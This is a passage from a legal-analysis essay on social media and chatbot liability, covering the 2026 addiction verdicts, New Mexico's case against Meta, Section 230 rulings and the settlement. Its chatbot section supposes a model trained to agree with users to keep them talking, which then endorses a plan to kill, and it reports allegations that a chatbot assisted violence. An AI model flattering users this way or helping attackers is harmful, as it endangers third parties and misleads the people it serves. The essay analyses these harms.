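According to jury instructions quoted by AEI, a think tank critical of the verdict, jurors could hold a company liable only for "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of its platform, and only if negligence in that design or operation was a substantial factor in causing the harm. They could not hold it liable for allowing other people's content to appear or for recommending that content to K.G.M.

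The jury was not allowed to consider recommendations, which makes the verdict much less useful to victims of mass violence, because engagement-optimizing systems work by recommending posts. The jury could consider Instagram's endless scroll and YouTube's autoplay, but these are hard to separate from recommendation, since autoplay needs a video to play next. The law firm Hollingsworth LLP lists algorithmic amplification among the features the plaintiff challenged.

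The evidence included internal messages. Common Dreams (2026) reproduces a campaign group's post quoting an Instagram employee who wrote, "We're basically pushers." The message is good evidence that someone at the company saw the danger, but it cannot show that Instagram injured this particular user.

On 25 March 2026, after nine days of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable to K.G.M. Her lawyers said the vote was ten to two, according to MLex. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, jurors found that the company had negligently designed or run its platform and had failed to warn of the danger, and that each failing was a substantial factor in causing harm. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, with Meta owing 70% and YouTube 30%. Because it also found malice, oppression or fraud, it added $3 million in punitive damages, for a total of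 $6 million.

The damages form from the Los Angeles Superior Court let jurors divide responsibility only between the two companies, and the shares had to add up to 100%. The form had no line for K.G.M.'s family, her genes or other apps, so the 70% does not mean that jurors blamed Instagram for 70% of her troubles. After a massacre, a comparable form would presumably have to include the killers, and the company's share might then be small.

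Meta answered that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). After the trial, it argued that K.G.M.'s addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos. Kuhl rejected the argument on 9 June and refused a new trial. In her view, Section 230 does not address the companies' design choices, and there was substantial evidence that those choices had harmed K.G.M., according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026).

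YouTube appealed in July (Fortune, 2026), and a Meta spokesperson told MediaPost that the company expected to win on appeal (*Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). For future cases, the appeal matters more than the verdict, because a jury's decision does not bind other courts.

### New Mexico's case for a whole population

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta on behalf of the state, so nobody had to prove what had injured a particular child. In the first of the case's two phases, a jury decided whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. Jurors were told to count the people under 18 who had used a platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. They counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in all. The count was based on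 how misleading information affected people's decisions to use the platforms, so the penalty does not establish that the platforms made anyone ill.

A judge dealt with injury in the second phase, which concerned public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, held that Meta had contributed substantially to a youth mental health crisis. The judge took guidance from the state's standard jury instruction on causation, under which a cause must contribute to the harm and be a significant link to it, but need not be the only explanation. An independent intervening cause can break the link. The instruction includes a but-for requirement only as an optional phrase.

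The state's main statistical witness, Zachary Ward, used a 2023 survey of New Mexico students and the medical literature to estimate that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. That was 21% of the children who had a mental health problem. His estimates for particular conditions ranged from 15% for lack of sleep to 40% for disordered eating among younger pupils.

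A child with no other evidence could not win a case with any of these figures. A share of 21% corresponds to a relative risk of about 1.27, close to the 1.3 in the earlier example about attacks on refugees, where every victim loses. The state could win with the same statistics because it sought a remedy for the whole population and did not have to identify the children in the 21%.

Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media harms mental health. The judge thought they had viewed the evidence too narrowly and preferred witnesses who had considered all of it, including the psychologist Jean Twenge, who cited experiments in which people became less lonely and depressed after cutting down on social media. Some of the other evidence was weaker. Students who used social media more than once an hour were 25% more likely to have attempted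 suicide than those who used it less, but unhappy teenagers may also spend more time online. Ward adjusted only for other influences that the survey had recorded.

Ward's estimates also covered social media in general, and American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms. To connect the harm with Meta, the judge relied partly on school staff who said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. Their accounts are reasonable evidence about schools, but they do not measure how much of the 21% is due to Meta.

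The New Mexico judge held Meta liable despite the gap. The judge followed a California case about lead paint, in which a court had held several manufacturers liable for a nuisance they had helped to create, without limiting each one's liability to its own contribution. But the judge reduced Meta's payment, partly to reflect its market share, and cut the programme proposed by the state's expert from 15 years to five. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. This combination of full liability and partial payment could suit violence cases in which several platforms spread the same hatred, although market share would be as poor a measure of each platform's contribution as it was in the German example.

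### Predators as intervening criminals

New Mexico also alleged that Meta's systems had introduced children to adults who exploited them. This claim is more like a mass violence case because someone other than the company deliberately committed a crime.

Internal evidence showed that Meta's staff found in June 2019 that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in an October 2020 chat that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of prohibited connections between adults and minors. The judge concluded that recommended connections between adults and adolescents did the most significant harm.

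The order did not cover WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, because WhatsApp does not recommend people or content. The judge therefore distinguished between providing a means of communication and recommending whom to communicate with, a distinction the German outage study could not make. But the judge relied on testimony and internal documents, and did not estimate how many children would have been safe if Instagram had not recommended anyone.

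A man who grooms a child makes a free and criminal choice, as the Buffalo gunman did. The judge considered whether other social media companies were an independent intervening cause, but not whether the predators were. That is a serious omission for anyone who wants to rely on the judgment in a violence case. There was a good argument that the predators were not an intervening cause, since Instagram had allegedly given an offender what he was looking for, and the company's own research had found this happening. A similar argument would apply to a feed that shows a killer his victim's address, but not to one that makes him angrier over several months.

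The judge rejected the Section 230 defence because the state's claim concerned Meta's designs rather than what users had posted, citing *Lemmon*, *Anderson* and a 2025 Nevada ruling against TikTok. But the judge refused to order changes to endless scroll and autoplay, partly because these features directly affect how content is presented, so an order might violate Section 230 or the First Amendment. It is awkward to say that Section 230 does not protect Meta from liability for its features but might bar an order to change them.

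For the next five years, Meta must not recommend a minor's account to an adult who has no connection with the minor. The five-year period pauses during an appeal if Meta posts a bond.

### Section 230 and the right to an early appeal

In the federal courts, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who had dismissed the Rohingya suit as filed too late, was handling about 2,400 addiction cases together. She ruled that Section 230 barred only some of the claims. Meta wanted to appeal before any trial, arguing that the statute protected it from being sued at all.

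American litigants normally can't appeal until there is a final judgment. The main exception here, the collateral order doctrine, allows an earlier appeal if a ruling conclusively settles a question, the question is separate from the merits, and an appeal after trial would come too late to protect the right at stake. A right not to stand trial can meet the last condition because it is lost once a trial takes place, but a defence to liability cannot, because an appeals court can still overturn the judgment.

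On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 provides only a defence to liability. Meta had relied on the statute's provision that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under inconsistent state law. Meta argued that if the second half already prevented liability, the first half must prevent lawsuits. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen answered that the first half might refer to suits for injunctions, and that legislators sometimes repeat themselves to be safe. She added that when Congress wants to protect someone from being sued, it says so explicitly, as it has in other statutes.

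She acknowledged that her court had sometimes described Section 230 as "immunity from suit", but it had never had to decide the point. The only other appeals court to decide it had reached the same conclusion as hers in 2016. Meta also failed the other two conditions, because Gonzalez Rogers had said she might reconsider the defence later, and because deciding whether a claim treats Meta as a publisher requires a close look at the claim itself.

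Critics think the ruling defeats the statute's purpose. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the statute's main benefit is to end bad cases early, because websites may delete lawful posts to avoid the cost of defending such cases. He cites an earlier opinion in which the Ninth Circuit warned of websites facing "death by ten thousand duck-bites". Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope similarly argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that many smaller services cannot afford the years of litigation that Meta can.

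The concern about small services is a good one, but trial judges can still dismiss a claim under Section 230 at the start. If a judge refuses, companies lose only the right to appeal immediately. An automatic right to appeal would also let a wealthy defendant delay even a strong case. The privacy group EPIC, which supported the plaintiffs, predicted in *Ninth Circuit Signals It Will Likely Not Address Section 230 Questions* (2026) that a ruling against immediate appeals would help claims reach discovery. However, the ruling does not make it easier to persuade the trial judge, and under the Rohingya decision a claim about ranking would probably still fail at that stage.

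### A federal trial that ended in its second week

The states' trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey led a larger group of states that accused Meta of misleading the public about risks to children and collecting data from children under 13. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, told the jury that internal studies had found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged publicly. The states also questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and accused him of publicly promoting a feature that encouraged teenagers to take breaks, although few teenagers used it (Ruwitch (2026), in *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

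On 26 August the parties settled, and Gonzalez Rogers entered the agreement as a court judgment the same day, according to PPC Land (2026). There was therefore no verdict, finding on causation or division of fault. Meta, which had denied the allegations, agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years. The size of the payment is weak evidence of causation, because a company may settle to avoid a larger penalty or more damaging testimony.

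The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the changes for users under 18, including a two-hour daily limit, a block on use between midnight and 6 am, and the option of a non-personalised feed. The feed option could help claimants in violence cases, who need to specify a safer design, because Meta can hardly call such a feed impossible once it offers one to American teenagers. But claimants would still have to show that a non-personalised feed would have prevented an attack, and it can still rank posts by their overall popularity.

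The settlement also provides for an independent auditor with extensive access to information. The audit covers the safety of minors, so it may produce nothing about violence, but it is a precedent for letting an outsider see what researchers in Myanmar could not. The first trials of school districts' claims are due in February 2027, according to *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026).

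### When the company's model writes the words

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT composes its own answers, so its developer will find it harder to rely on Section 230, which covers only other people's content. One expert interviewed by American University (2026) said the design theory behind the addiction verdicts "could land even harder" on chatbots for this reason. A newspaper column is the newspaper's own content even if the columnist learned from other writers and answers readers' letters. This comparison weakens a defense that developers might raise, that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to what the user types.

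Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the complaints allege that the chatbot assisted violence or failed to discourage it, among other harms. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

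If ChatGPT helps a user choose a target, the company's product has contributed to the attack, whereas answering an ordinary question without detecting the user's intentions is closer to an omission. OpenAI made this kind of argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. The man accused of the shooting had used ChatGPT, but the company said the chatbot had given him factual information available from public sources and had not encouraged violence. That defence is reasonable if the answers made no difference to the attack, but less so if they helped with its timing or the use of the weapon.

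In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 for violent content. It considered telling the police but decided that the account did not show a credible and imminent plan. The family of a girl wounded at the school has sued the company. In the Buffalo case, nobody alleged that Meta's staff had read the gunman's plans. OpenAI, by contrast, had identified the user, so the dispute is about how dangerous the user appeared and whether the company had a duty to warn anyone.

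American law has a partial model for such a duty. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI is not its users' therapist, and a duty to report every alarming conversation would mean reporting many harmless people to the police. A duty limited to cases in which staff have reviewed an account and found a serious threat would avoid much of that problem. The family would still face the usual causation question of whether the police would have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them.

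This claim does not depend on optimization for engagement. A company that wanted its users to leave quickly could also fail to report a threat. Engagement would matter more if a plaintiff could show that a developer had trained its chatbot to agree with users because agreement kept them talking, and that the chatbot had then endorsed a user's plan to kill. The chatbot's role would resemble the ranking system's role in the kidnapping rumour, except that the developer's own product would also have written the message.

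No court appears to have decided whether Section 230, the lack of a duty or the attacker's own choice defeats these claims about violence. The New Mexico judge did find it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that users would misuse chatbots in ways that harmed themselves or others. Meta had said it was surprised that people misused its chatbots for sexual conversations, although it had spent much of the trial describing how teenagers evaded its safety tools. The finding concerned sexualised conversations, and a court might well consider murder much less foreseeable.

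### What carries over to mass violence

| Type of case | Whose words are at issue? | Who directly harms the victim? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | Usually nobody's in particular | No third party | Separating design from content |
| Child exploitation | Often the predator's | The predator | Section 230 and the predator's choice |
| Chatbot and violence | The model's | The attacker | Duty and the attacker's choice |
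| Feed and mass violence | Other users' | The attackers | Section 230 and the attackers' choice |

The addiction plaintiffs succeeded by leaving the content of posts out of their case. They could do this because an endless feed of recipes can keep a teenager awake as well as an endless feed of hatred can. The approach does not work for a massacre because, as in the Buffalo case, the victims need the posts to explain the killers' choice, and relying on the posts restores the company's immunity. In the hypothetical village, the 30 men joined the attack because of the content of the rumour, so a jury that could not consider the company's decision to recommend the rumour would have almost nothing left to consider.

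Chatbot cases avoid this difficulty, so they will be a better test of whether courts reject violence claims mainly because the killer, not the company, carried out the attack. If judges refuse to hold a developer liable even when its own model encouraged an attack, changing Section 230 would do little for the victims of engagement ranking. If the plaintiffs win, Section 230 immunity will look like the larger obstacle. But a chatbot's influence on a lone gunman may be much easier to prove than a feed's influence on a crowd, because a chatbot usually talks to one person at a time and the company can read the whole conversation afterwards.

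New Mexico's approach is the most promising of these for cases of mass violence because a government can seek a remedy for a population without proving who caused each injury. A state could ask a court to stop a platform from recommending posts that call for attacks on a minority, and to make the company pay for some of the damage. The state would need evidence about violence comparable to Ward's evidence about mental health, and it would have to overcome Section 230. The people who most need such a suit may also live under a government that will not bring one, as the Rohingya did in Myanmar, where the state itself was killing them.
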